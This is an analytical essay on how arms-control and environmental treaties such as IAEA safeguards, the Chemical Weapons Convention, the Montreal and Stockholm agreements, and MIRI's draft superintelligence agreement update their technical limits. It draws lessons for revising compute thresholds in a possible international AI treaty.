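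The Board changed the rules in stages. In 1992 it reaffirmed that the Agency could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, a right the Agency already had under the standard agreement but had hardly used. In 1995 it endorsed further measures that needed no new legal authority, such as wiping surfaces to test for traces of uranium in places inspectors could already visit. The remaining measures needed new authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each state can conclude with the Agency in addition to its safeguards agreement.

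A state that accepts the protocol must declare its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, as well as its fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material and its manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places to check the declaration, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with two hours'.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol took six years from the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, which is slow by the standards of AI. An amendment to the NPT would probably have taken much longer, if it had succeeded at all. Any of some thirty governments could have vetoed it, and it would have bound nobody until a majority of the parties had ratified it. The protocol needed only the approval of the IAEA's Board and one willing state, and Australia brought the first one into force in December 1997.

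At the 1995 review conference, the parties said that the Agency should become better at detecting undeclared activities and that states should support the Board's decisions to that end. This gave the Board political backing while the details were still being negotiated, and the roughly 190 parties never had to agree on how many hours' notice an inspector should give.

### The states that stayed out

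Because the Board did not amend the treaty, the stronger rules bind only the states that accept them. By 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which also had an additional protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 countries without nuclear weapons, a quarter of all such countries, that had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt are among them. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it, so it could stop when it chose.

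The gap affects what the Agency can conclude. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both instruments, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a repost of the Agency's summary. For a state without the protocol, its conclusion covers only the material that the state has declared, and Iraq's declared material had also been in order. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the states of most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections.

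A smaller reform followed the same pattern. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections. In 2005 the Board decided that the original text was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. Nearly two decades later, 15 states still had the old text, by the IAEA's count. The Board could not force them to adopt the new one, but the Agency no longer draws any conclusion about whether they comply. This puts some pressure on governments, mainly those that want a clean record.

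Voluntary acceptance would probably weaken an AI treaty more than it has weakened nuclear safeguards. Most of the countries without an additional protocol have little or no nuclear industry, so their absence matters less than one might expect from how many there are. Only a few countries can train frontier models. If an agency's council approved stricter inspections of data centres and one of those countries declined them, the others would have good reason to decline as well.

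### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ties the agency to the review more closely than the NPT does. The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose highest body is the conference of the parties. The conference meets every year and holds a special session about every five years to review the convention. The convention requires the review to take scientific and technological developments into account, which the NPT does not. The OPCW's director-general appoints a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts, which writes a report before each review. The director-general then sends the report to the parties with comments.

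The board's 2018 and 2023 reports reached the parties on time, but both conferences failed to agree on a final document, mainly because of disputes over chemical weapons attacks in Syria. In June 2018 a majority of the parties had voted to let the OPCW name those responsible for such attacks, over the opposition of Russia, Syria, Iran and others, and the dispute continued at the review conference that November. As a result, the parties never responded jointly to either report. The director-general could still act on advice within the office's own powers, such as advice on laboratory methods and inspectors' equipment. Recommendations that needed governments' agreement had to wait or be adopted outside the review conference, as a change to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals was in 2019.

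The convention therefore had a closer link and a duty to consider the science, but its review conference still deadlocked. The consensus rule explains this better than the distance between the scientists and the delegates does. In April 2021 the same parties met in an ordinary session, where they could vote, and suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has review conferences but no agency. Its reviews are also supposed to consider new science, but governments supply most of the papers themselves, and a support unit with a few staff handles administration. When the first conference met in March 1980, the United States had begun to ask about an anthrax outbreak that had killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk the year before. The Soviet Union blamed tainted meat. The delegates had no inspectors to send and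 adopted a final declaration without settling the matter. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

The Soviet weapons programme, which Wasil and colleagues date from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people. Two more review conferences took place before it ended. Outsiders learned its extent from defectors.

Governments tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts began studying methods in 1991, negotiators drafted a protocol, and the United States rejected it in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report two American objections: a country could still hide banned work at undeclared sites, and inspectors might learn companies' secrets. In 2022 the ninth review conference set up a working group to consider verification and a way of reviewing new science, among other measures, but its December 2024 session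 ended without agreement.

A monitoring agency can miss cheating, as the IAEA did for years in Iraq. But the IAEA's board and technical staff could work out what they had missed and change their methods. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such institution when the Soviet biological weapons programme came to light, so the task fell to negotiators who needed everyone's agreement.

### What writers on AI agreements take from this

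Several proposals for AI copy the division between the NPT and the IAEA. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) say that the treaty provides political and legal commitments while the Agency provides independent verification, and they want a similar pairing for limits on AI training. They concede that the arrangement failed to stop North Korea but consider it the most successful model available. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes two separate institutions, with an agreement on secure chips as the treaty. It argues that the agency needs the treaty's support, and that the international aviation and shipping bodies other writers take as models have no non-proliferation regime to support them.

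Wasil and colleagues conclude from the Biological Weapons Convention that an AI agreement without verification would probably fail. They also want the agency to have strong technical staff who could follow new developments and find new ways to detect violations. The IAEA's response to Iraq fits that advice.

Others accept only part of the model. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, want a clear separation between policymakers and the experts who assess AI's risks, but would let one governance organisation set standards and possibly monitor compliance with them. They expect negotiations on verification to be hard, citing the fraught talks over the Chemical Weapons Convention and the failed ones over the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the usual doubts about an "IAEA for AI", including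 that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that private companies play a much larger part in AI. It reports that several authors would rather combine features of the IAEA with those of the IPCC and other bodies.

The physical difference between plutonium and compute matters for the review as well as for the inspections. For decades the IAEA has used the same rough figure, 8 kilograms, for the amount of plutonium from which a state could make a bomb. Nobody has found a way to halve that amount every year or two, so the NPT can survive a review conference that decides nothing. A compute threshold goes out of date too quickly for an AI treaty to do the same. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this and depart from the nuclear model here, suggesting that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold and that regulators have the power to change it quickly.

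## The case for scheduled assessments that lead to a decision

A panel that revises a compute threshold regularly, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, needs a date to report by and a body that has to take up the report. A treaty can provide both by requiring an assessment every few years and requiring the parties to review their controls in light of it. It can also give them a quick way to tighten those controls. Governments still make the decision, but no single government can put off the assessment, and those that want a stricter limit don't need a new round of ratification to get it.

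The Montreal Protocol has worked this way since its first review, and its 1987 limits have changed so much that they are now mostly of historical interest.

### The clauses in the ozone treaty

The protocol controls chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The main ones in 1987 were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides the secretariat and publishes the text.

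UNEP's *Article 6* requires the parties to "assess the control measures" beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened.

Article 2(9) covers what the parties can do next. In the current version, given in UNEP's *Article 2*, an adjustment goes through four steps:

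1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties make "every effort" to agree by consensus.
3. If that fails, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change binds every party, normally six months after the official notice goes out.

Under the two articles, the parties *shall* assess their controls, but they *may* decide to adjust them. A conference that received an alarming report, discussed it and left every limit unchanged would still fully comply with the treaty. The parties must therefore review the evidence on time, and they have a fairly easy procedure for acting on it if they choose to.

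The 1987 negotiators went further for one limit. The original text of UNEP's *Article 2* included a 50 per cent cut in CFCs from mid-1998, which "will apply unless the Parties decide otherwise". The Parties had to consider the matter in the light of the Article 6 assessments, and to cancel the cut they would have needed two-thirds of the votes, from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. A government that wanted to stay at the earlier limit would therefore have needed a very large coalition, and deadlock would have produced the cut.

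The limits apply to a weighted total. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage done by a tonne of it compared with a tonne of CFC-11. If a country produces $m_i$ tonnes of chemical $i$, which has a potential of $p_i$, its calculated level of production is

$L = \sum_i m_i p_i$

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties adjust the ozone-depleting potentials used to weight each substance, as well as the limits. The 1987 text gave CFC-115 a potential of 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes of it counted as 600 tonnes toward the limits. Two years later the scientific panel put the figure at 0.3 to 0.5. The treaty still lists 0.6, which shows that a new scientific estimate may not lead to an adjustment when nobody has much reason to ask for one.

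Article 2(10) ties the addition of new chemicals to the assessments as well, but that takes an amendment.

### Three panels, and the engineers on one of them

The first review used four panels, but the parties merged the technology and economics panels in 1990, leaving three. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the state of the ozone layer and the chemicals in the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what the extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies what could replace a controlled chemical, how soon and at what cost.

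This division helps keep disputes separate. A government that thinks the engineers have underestimated the cost of a new refrigerant can say so without disputing the chemistry of the stratosphere. If a single panel had published both judgements in one report, a dispute over the weaker cost estimate could have discredited the chemistry too.

The technology panel was the unusual one. Attempts to assess CFC substitutes in the 1970s had gone badly, according to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology. Two American studies in 1979 relied on industry for much of their information. One concluded that the United States could cut CFCs by no more than 25 per cent at any price, and the other put the limit at 50 per cent. Officials who suspected that deeper cuts were possible lacked the technical knowledge to prove it.

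The organisers of the 1989 panel recruited engineers mostly from companies that used CFCs, such as makers of electronics and refrigerators. They put the engineers in working groups on particular uses so that, for example, people who cleaned circuit boards for a living could judge ways of cleaning them. They excluded the companies that produced CFCs until 1990, after the first assessment, because negotiators remembered years of obstruction by those companies.

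User companies had a reason to lend their best people. The protocol had already committed governments to halving CFCs, and stricter limits looked likely, so these companies needed alternatives and could find them faster by working together. The engineers also had competing interests, so anyone promoting one solvent would face colleagues who preferred another and knew enough to notice an inflated claim. Issues in Science and Technology adds that the method failed when participants believed they could block further controls. In those cases, industry sent weaker people and the reports were poorer.

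The panel's current rules, in UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, forbid it to recommend policy but allow it to make technical recommendations if the parties ask for them. Governments nominate the members and the parties appoint them for up to four years, but members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies. They work by consensus and must report minority views. An earlier version of the rules, UNEP's *Annex V*, already required members to disclose each year any business interest in the controlled chemicals or their alternatives.

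### From the 1989 assessments to the London limits

The first review began earlier than required. Government experts set up the four panels in October 1988, before the protocol entered into force. The parties approved the panels at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, and set deadlines by counting back from the second meeting, planned for 1990. UNEP's *Annex VI* required the panels to deliver their reports ten months before that meeting, and the secretariat to circulate a consolidated version at least eight months before it.

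The parties also created a working group, open to all of them, to consolidate the four reports and draft amendments based on the result (United Nations, 1989). The delegates who read the findings therefore had to write treaty language from them. UNEP's *Final Report* describes a 1989 session at which the panels' chairmen presented their conclusions and took questions. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the scientific panel, explained how different sets of controls would affect the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere.

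The most important finding in UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) was that atmospheric chlorine, then about 3 parts per billion, would at least double during the next century even if every country complied with the 1987 limits. The Antarctic ozone hole had appeared when chlorine was between 1.5 and 2 parts per billion, so a treaty that halved CFCs would never close it. Getting back below 2 parts per billion would require a complete end to CFCs, halons and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Each further year of CFC emissions at the then-current rate would delay the recovery by about five years.

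The technology panel completed the argument by finding that countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000, provided that the new substitutes proved safe and reached the market. Its experts disagreed about halons. Most thought an orderly phase-out was possible by 2005, while others thought it was too early to set any timetable.

The parties met in London in June 1990 and adopted new limits for both groups of chemicals. UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) gives the limits as percentages of each country's 1986 level.

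| | Limits of 1987 | Limits adopted in London |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Halons | Held at 100% from 1992 | Held at 100% from 1992, 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 except for essential uses |

The parties went further on halons than the engineers had, and dealt with the doubt by allowing an exception for essential uses. The new schedule for CFCs dropped the cut due in 1993, so the rules on paper became slightly looser for eighteen months. This never mattered, because the parties also committed in London to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At that review, in Copenhagen, they moved the CFC phase-out date for developed countries forward to 1996.

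The panels deserve only part of the credit for London. At Helsinki in May 1989, before the panels had finished, governments declared that they wanted to end CFCs by 2000 at the latest. Earlier science, especially on the ozone hole, had persuaded them. The panels' narrower contribution was to show that the existing limits could not work even with perfect compliance, and that industry could meet much stricter ones.

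The panels did not settle the date either. In Hansard (1990), a British minister described the European Community's position as ending CFCs by 1997 "or at least before 2000". UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that many developed countries wanted 1997, while developing countries asked who would pay for the substitutes and how they would get the technology. The parties agreed on 2000 and a fund. Some dissatisfied governments signed a separate declaration, reproduced in UNEP (1990), promising to end CFCs by 1997.

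UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting* explains that the lawyers had to write two texts. The stricter limits could be made by adjustment, but carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and some further CFCs were new to the protocol and needed an amendment. Both texts came from the same assessment and meeting. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The amendment entered into force in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

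Later assessments had a similar role. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, describes the 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994 assessments as input to the amendments and adjustments that followed.

### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

Scheduled reviews do little to catch a violation that begins between them or that the parties hide. By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned nearly all production of CFC-11 worldwide, and governments had reported almost none since 2006. In May 2018 a team led by NOAA's Stephen Montzka reported in *Nature* that the concentration of the gas in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. Old foams and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, and the most likely cause was new, unreported production.

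The protocol has no inspectors and relies on each government to report its own production. The evidence came from air samples that research institutions collected for their own purposes. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, named Chinese foam factories that admitted using CFC-11. A year after Montzka's paper, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China.

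At their annual meeting that November, the parties asked the scientific and technology panels for special reports on the gas instead of waiting for the next four-year assessment. China increased its inspections and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise.

Governments could respond quickly because the treaty had standing panels and a yearly meeting as well as a schedule. Detection was weaker, and the production had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. Much of the world was also too far from a measuring station for scientists to locate the remaining emissions. Governments have since tried to fill the gaps, and UNEP's list of recent decisions includes one on improving regional monitoring of the atmosphere.

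Violations of an AI treaty would be harder to detect, since a secret training run releases nothing into the air that a laboratory abroad could measure. Chip sales and electricity use might reveal such a run, but someone would have to monitor them, which a panel that meets every year or two to read published papers would not do.

### One chemical at a time

The Stockholm Convention, adopted in 2001, starts an assessment in a different way. It restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years, build up in living things and travel long distances. Its review has no fixed date for any particular chemical. A party that wants to add one sends a proposal to the convention's Review Committee, 31 experts whom governments designate and the conference of the parties appoints. Article 8 then lays down the route:

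1. *Screening.* The committee checks the proposal against criteria in the treaty, some of them numerical. A half-life in water of more than two months, for example, counts as evidence of persistence.
2. *Risk profile.* It judges whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to justify global action. A lack of full scientific certainty does not stop the proposal.
3. *Risk management evaluation.* It examines possible controls, alternatives and costs.
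4. *Recommendation.* It advises the conference whether to list the chemical and how to control it.
5. *Decision.* The conference "shall decide" whether to list it, taking due account of the committee's advice.

This duty is stronger than the one in the Montreal Protocol. The conference can refuse a recommendation, but the treaty requires it to decide. Unlike the ozone panels, the committee may also recommend what the parties should do.

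The pesticide endosulfan took about four years to go through all five steps. The European Community proposed listing it in 2007. India, a major producer, objected throughout, and its objection would probably have blocked the proposal in a body that needed consensus. But the Stockholm committee can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. It voted the proposal through screening in October 2008, adopted the risk profile in October 2009 and recommended a ban, with exemptions, in October 2010. The conference listed endosulfan in April 2011, and India joined the consensus after securing exemptions for a number of crops. The listing took effect in October 2012 for the parties that had not opted out.

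The conference has eventually listed almost every chemical that the committee has recommended, so the committee's advice is influential. Its ability to vote probably contributes to this influence. Under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals and has a similar committee, a single party at the conference can block a listing.

The method would suit the parts of an AI treaty that consist of lists, such as prohibited capabilities or training techniques. A state worried about a new technique could force the others to examine it without waiting for a general review. The method would suit a compute threshold less well, because everyone already knows that the threshold will need revising, and a process that begins only when a government complains adds a step.

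### How much of this the AI proposals contain

Most proposals for AI include a scientific body but leave its link to the rules for later. Ho and colleagues suggest a Commission on Frontier AI that would build expert agreement about the risks and opportunities of advanced systems, and they mention the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel as a precedent. They are discussing functions rather than drafting clauses, so they do not set a date for the commission's reports or require the separate standard-setting organisation to respond. As described, their commission resembles the Montreal panel, but without equivalents of the Protocol's Article 6 or Article 2(9) it would work more like the IPCC.

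A framework convention is another way to postpone the question. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes one that states could conclude quickly, with protocols on specific problems to follow. Any numerical limits, and the procedure for changing them, would presumably go in a protocol. The ozone treaties followed the same order. The 1985 framework convention committed states to research and cooperation, and the 1987 protocol added the dates, panels and voting rules.

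The hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas favour would shorten the wait, but its drafters would still have to decide whether the rest of the institution must respond to a scientific report.

A 2023 open letter calling for an international AI treaty asks for global compute thresholds and a procedure for lowering them as training methods improve. This fixes the direction of change, much as the London text did when it scheduled a review to speed up its own cuts. But the letter doesn't specify who would calculate the new thresholds or who would vote on them. Al Ramiah and colleagues answer the second question by giving the power to regulators, which takes part of the decision away from the conference.

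A complete AI version would need very few changes to the ozone text. An AI protocol might require the parties to convene panels every January, receive the reports by July and consider the threshold in December. It could put the threshold in an annex that a two-thirds majority can adjust. It could also revive the 1987 default, so that a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP fell to $5 \times 10^{24}$ after a year and halved again the year after, unless the parties voted to keep it unchanged.

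### How far the ozone comparison holds

The ozone negotiators could compare proposed cuts on a single scale, the concentration of chlorine in the atmosphere. Laboratories could measure it in parts per billion, and scientists knew roughly how much had been in the air when the ozone hole appeared. Models could estimate the future concentration under each proposed cut, though the 1989 panel admitted that the models had serious gaps.

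Compute is easy to count but harder to interpret, because training methods become more efficient. An AI treaty could imitate the ozone weights by limiting effective compute. If training methods are now $a$ times as efficient as when the treaty opened for signature, a run of $C$ FLOP would count as $aC$. The parties would then update $a$ and keep the limit fixed. But nobody can measure $a$ as a chemist measures the reactivity of a gas, because it differs from task to task and some of the improvements that determine it are trade secrets. The ozone hole began when chlorine reached 2 parts per billion, but nobody has identified a similar level of effective compute at which harm begins. A panel could offer a range, but governments would argue about which end of it to use.

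The analogy is strongest in the number of producers. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) reports that about fifteen companies sponsored a joint study of CFC alternatives, on which the scientific panel drew. Canada, the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for about 80 per cent of consumption of the controlled chemicals. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated, with most of the leading developers in two countries, so an agreement would need few participants to cover nearly all large training runs. But the absence of one or two states could make the agreement worthless.

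Concentration also makes it harder to find engineers for the panel. Companies that used CFCs knew a great deal about them and had no interest in protecting the producers' sales, but most companies that use AI systems have never trained a frontier model. A panel that excluded the developers, as the ozone panel first excluded the producers, would have to rely on academics, government institutes and independent testers, who often depend on the developers for access. Developers invited to join would send their best people only if they expected the limits to tighten anyway.

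The objection about substitutes is more serious, although historians disagree about what the ozone case shows. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives began long before the protocol and made it easier for governments to act. If so, the assessments succeeded because industry was ready. But the threat of regulation may also have helped drive that progress. In the two pessimistic studies of 1979, experts found no way to cut American use by more than half. Ten years later the panels called a 95 per cent cut feasible, and much of the progress came after governments had threatened to regulate. Both accounts can be partly true, and the second gives some hope that a limit on training would push developers towards safer methods or smaller specialised systems.

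Even so, a manufacturer that gave up CFCs could go on selling refrigerators, whereas a developer that stops at a compute limit may have nothing to sell in place of the more capable model. Its government may also think it is giving up a military advantage. The ozone panels could also offer governments limited reassurance about cost, which an AI panel probably could not. They judged, in UNEP's synthesis of their reports, that the first 50 per cent cut in CFC use would have little or no net cost, and that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer far outweighed the costs. They warned, however, that estimates for the remaining cuts varied widely and that a very rapid phase-out would cost substantially more.

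## The case for letting the agency change technical limits

Even the Montreal Protocol's quick procedure takes about a year to turn a proposal into a binding limit, which was fast enough for refrigerants. But a developer can train a frontier model in a few months, so a compute threshold that tests have shown to be too high could stay in force while developers train several more models under it.

Some writers conclude that where waiting is dangerous, the agency that sees the evidence should be able to change a technical limit immediately. Governments would still write the treaty's aims and prohibitions, and they could reverse the agency's decisions. Al Ramiah and colleagues lean towards this view, as they would let regulators revise a threshold quickly. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt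 work on superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every cognitive task.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles with notes on each. They describe their numbers as best guesses. The main limits are these:

- States prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP.
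- Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Further training of models that already exist must stay below $10^{23}$ FLOP.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres) must sit in a declared and monitored facility.

These numbers depend on one another. A cluster that performs $R$ operations a second needs

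$t = C / R$

seconds to complete a run of $C$ FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. An owner of a small undeclared cluster is therefore unlikely to get past the ban. If the agency lowered the ban to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the same cluster could pass it in about ten weeks. To keep the two-year margin, the agency would also have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two. Diplomats could easily miss such a knock-on effect, which is one reason to let engineers handle the numbers.

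Two bodies run the treaty. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body is the monitoring agency. The Council appoints the agency's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall him or her at any time.

### From a test to a new limit

Under Article XIII, the agency may require tests on any model that comes out of declared training. Its own staff run the tests, using methods the agency chooses, and the results "inform" whether the thresholds need revising. The staff can test models of different sizes to learn how much capability a given amount of training now produces. They can also notice when a new way of prompting makes an old model much more capable. The agency can look into a danger without a request from a government and without waiting for a company to publish anything.

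Under Article III, the agency proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare, and the boundary of the research that the treaty restricts because it would make training cheaper or monitoring harder. These urgent changes last thirty days unless the Council approves them, and each Council member has a veto.

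Suppose the agency tests a model trained with $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and finds that it can do most of the work of designing a stronger successor. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban threshold to $10^{23}$ FLOP. All parties must enforce the new threshold from that day, but on 31 March the old one returns unless the United States and China have both approved the change.

The draft is less clear about changes that are not urgent. Article III has the agency "propose" them, which suggests a new limit takes effect only once the Council approves it. Article XIV says the agency "may change" definitions subject to the Council's veto, which suggests a new limit applies until a member objects. A government that preferred the old limit could keep it by staying silent under the first reading, but would have to cast a veto under the second. Oddly, the second reading would also mean that a routine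 change would stand if the Council did nothing, while an emergency change would lapse.

If the agency's monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, Article IV also lets it pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Developers might fear this power more. The article sets no time limit on the pause, although either Council member could veto it.

### What remains for the review conference

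The Council convenes a review conference of all the parties every three years, though Scher and colleagues add that the interval may need to be shorter. The conference assesses how the agreement is working, but Article XIV gives it no power to change anything. Only the Council can adopt amendments, which it does by consensus, and they take effect immediately. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but can reject.

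The draft does not expressly require the agency to send its test results to the conference. Under Article XIII, the agency may give the parties a summary, and the Director-General may release details if doing so could reduce the chance of human extinction. The United States and China would have the results anyway, because Article X entitles them to everything the agency receives or produces. The other delegations might have to judge a limit without knowing which tests led to it. A drafter could fix this with one sentence requiring the Director-General to report all test results and threshold changes before each conference.

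Scher and colleagues cite the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way to strengthen a treaty that is hard to amend. Those conferences have often ended with no agreed document, and the IAEA's Board was mainly responsible for strengthening inspections after Iraq. But the MIRI draft follows the Board's example more than the conferences', since it lets a small council and its staff make technical changes.

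### A version with fifteen votes

Another version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It keeps the thirty-day power but spreads control among more governments. A conference of the parties meets at least once a year. The Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The other ten are elected by region.

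When an urgent change comes before this Council, the members have 24 hours to look for consensus. If they fail, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep a lower threshold in force, even if the United States and China both voted against it. Other technical changes also need a majority.

The main text is harder to amend. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all parties must then accept it. *Article XIV* of the website version also provides a shorter route, in which an amendment recommended by the Council counts as approved unless a party rejects it within ninety days.

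The two versions rest on different guesses about what governments would accept. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can respond fastest when few parties have to approve a change, and that the United States and China will have an outsized say in any case. The notes on the book's website describe a world in which many governments recognise the danger and want to share in running the treaty. The notes acknowledge that such a central agency needs more trust between states, and mention an American-Chinese treaty as an alternative.

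### Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The nearest working precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives its agency much less power. An annex to the convention contains lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must check. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so a missing entry weakens the monitoring but not the ban.

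Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, a change to the schedules goes through these steps:

1. A party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who circulates it to all the others.
2. The Director-General evaluates its consequences within 60 days.
3. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends adopting or rejecting it within 90 days of its receipt.
4. The recommendation takes effect as a decision if no party objects within another 90 days.
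5. If a party does object, the conference of the parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
6. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the conference sets a different period.

If the Council uses its full 90 days and nobody objects, a change to the lists takes about a year. To amend the main text, a majority of all parties must vote in favour at a special conference, with none against, and every state that voted for the amendment must then ratify it. The convention therefore puts the lists, which were expected to change, under a much lighter rule than the obligations.

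The proposal on the book's website also has a no-objection period, but it applies the period to amendments to the main text and leaves out the fifth step. If a single party rejected an amendment, the amendment would need every party's acceptance, and no conference could outvote the objector. The first attempt to change the chemical schedules shows how much that step can matter.

### How the Novichok agents reached the list

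On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed a local woman. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. OPCW experts took samples and by 12 April had confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any schedule.

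No one proposed listing it for another six months. The Director-General can evaluate proposals under Article XV but cannot make them. The states could also have acted much earlier, because Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, had published the structures of several Novichoks in 2008.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. Russia responded in late November by proposing five. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a report by a network of non-governmental groups, notes that both proposals covered the Salisbury poison. The Council recommended the three countries' proposal on 14 January 2019, the last permitted day. It voted on Russia's proposal in February and did not adopt it. Many delegations would have accepted the first four families but doubted that the fifth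 met the criteria for Schedule 1.

On 9 April Russia objected to the first result and Burundi to the second. Russia acted with five days left in the no-objection period. Under Article XV, its objection only sent the three countries' proposal to the November conference, where two-thirds of the votes would be enough to adopt it. If each party had a veto, Russia would have defeated the proposal that day. Burundi's objection sent the Russian proposal to the conference too, although the Council had not adopted that proposal.

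The four proposing governments used the time to negotiate, and OPCW staff took part. In September Russia submitted a modified text that took account of the Director-General's evaluation and the Council's debate, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November, and the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that it did so by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after the others accepted its alternative.

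By objecting, Russia got most of its own list adopted. The other parties could probably have outvoted it, but they preferred a deal. The objection may have improved the result, since the two texts together covered more chemicals than the first one alone. The Director-General's evaluation also gave the negotiators technical grounds for changing the disputed part of the Russian text.

The case is weak evidence that the procedure is fast. The conference decided more than 13 months after the first proposal, and the changes came into force in June 2020, over two years after the attack in Salisbury. They were the first changes to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. A single case that involved a death, laboratory proof and intense public attention cannot show that the procedure would work for a less conspicuous danger.

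The Salisbury case supports one part of MIRI's argument. An agency that could act on its own findings might have put the chemical on the list in April 2018 and let governments debate it afterwards. The delay did limited harm because the convention already prohibited using the poison. An AI treaty that bans only what exceeds a numerical limit would still allow dangerous activity below it, so a delay in changing the limit could do more harm.

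| | Scher and colleagues | Version on the book's website | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a technical change | The agency | The agency | Any party |
| Soonest it can apply | The same day, if urgent | The same day, if urgent | After about nine months to a year |
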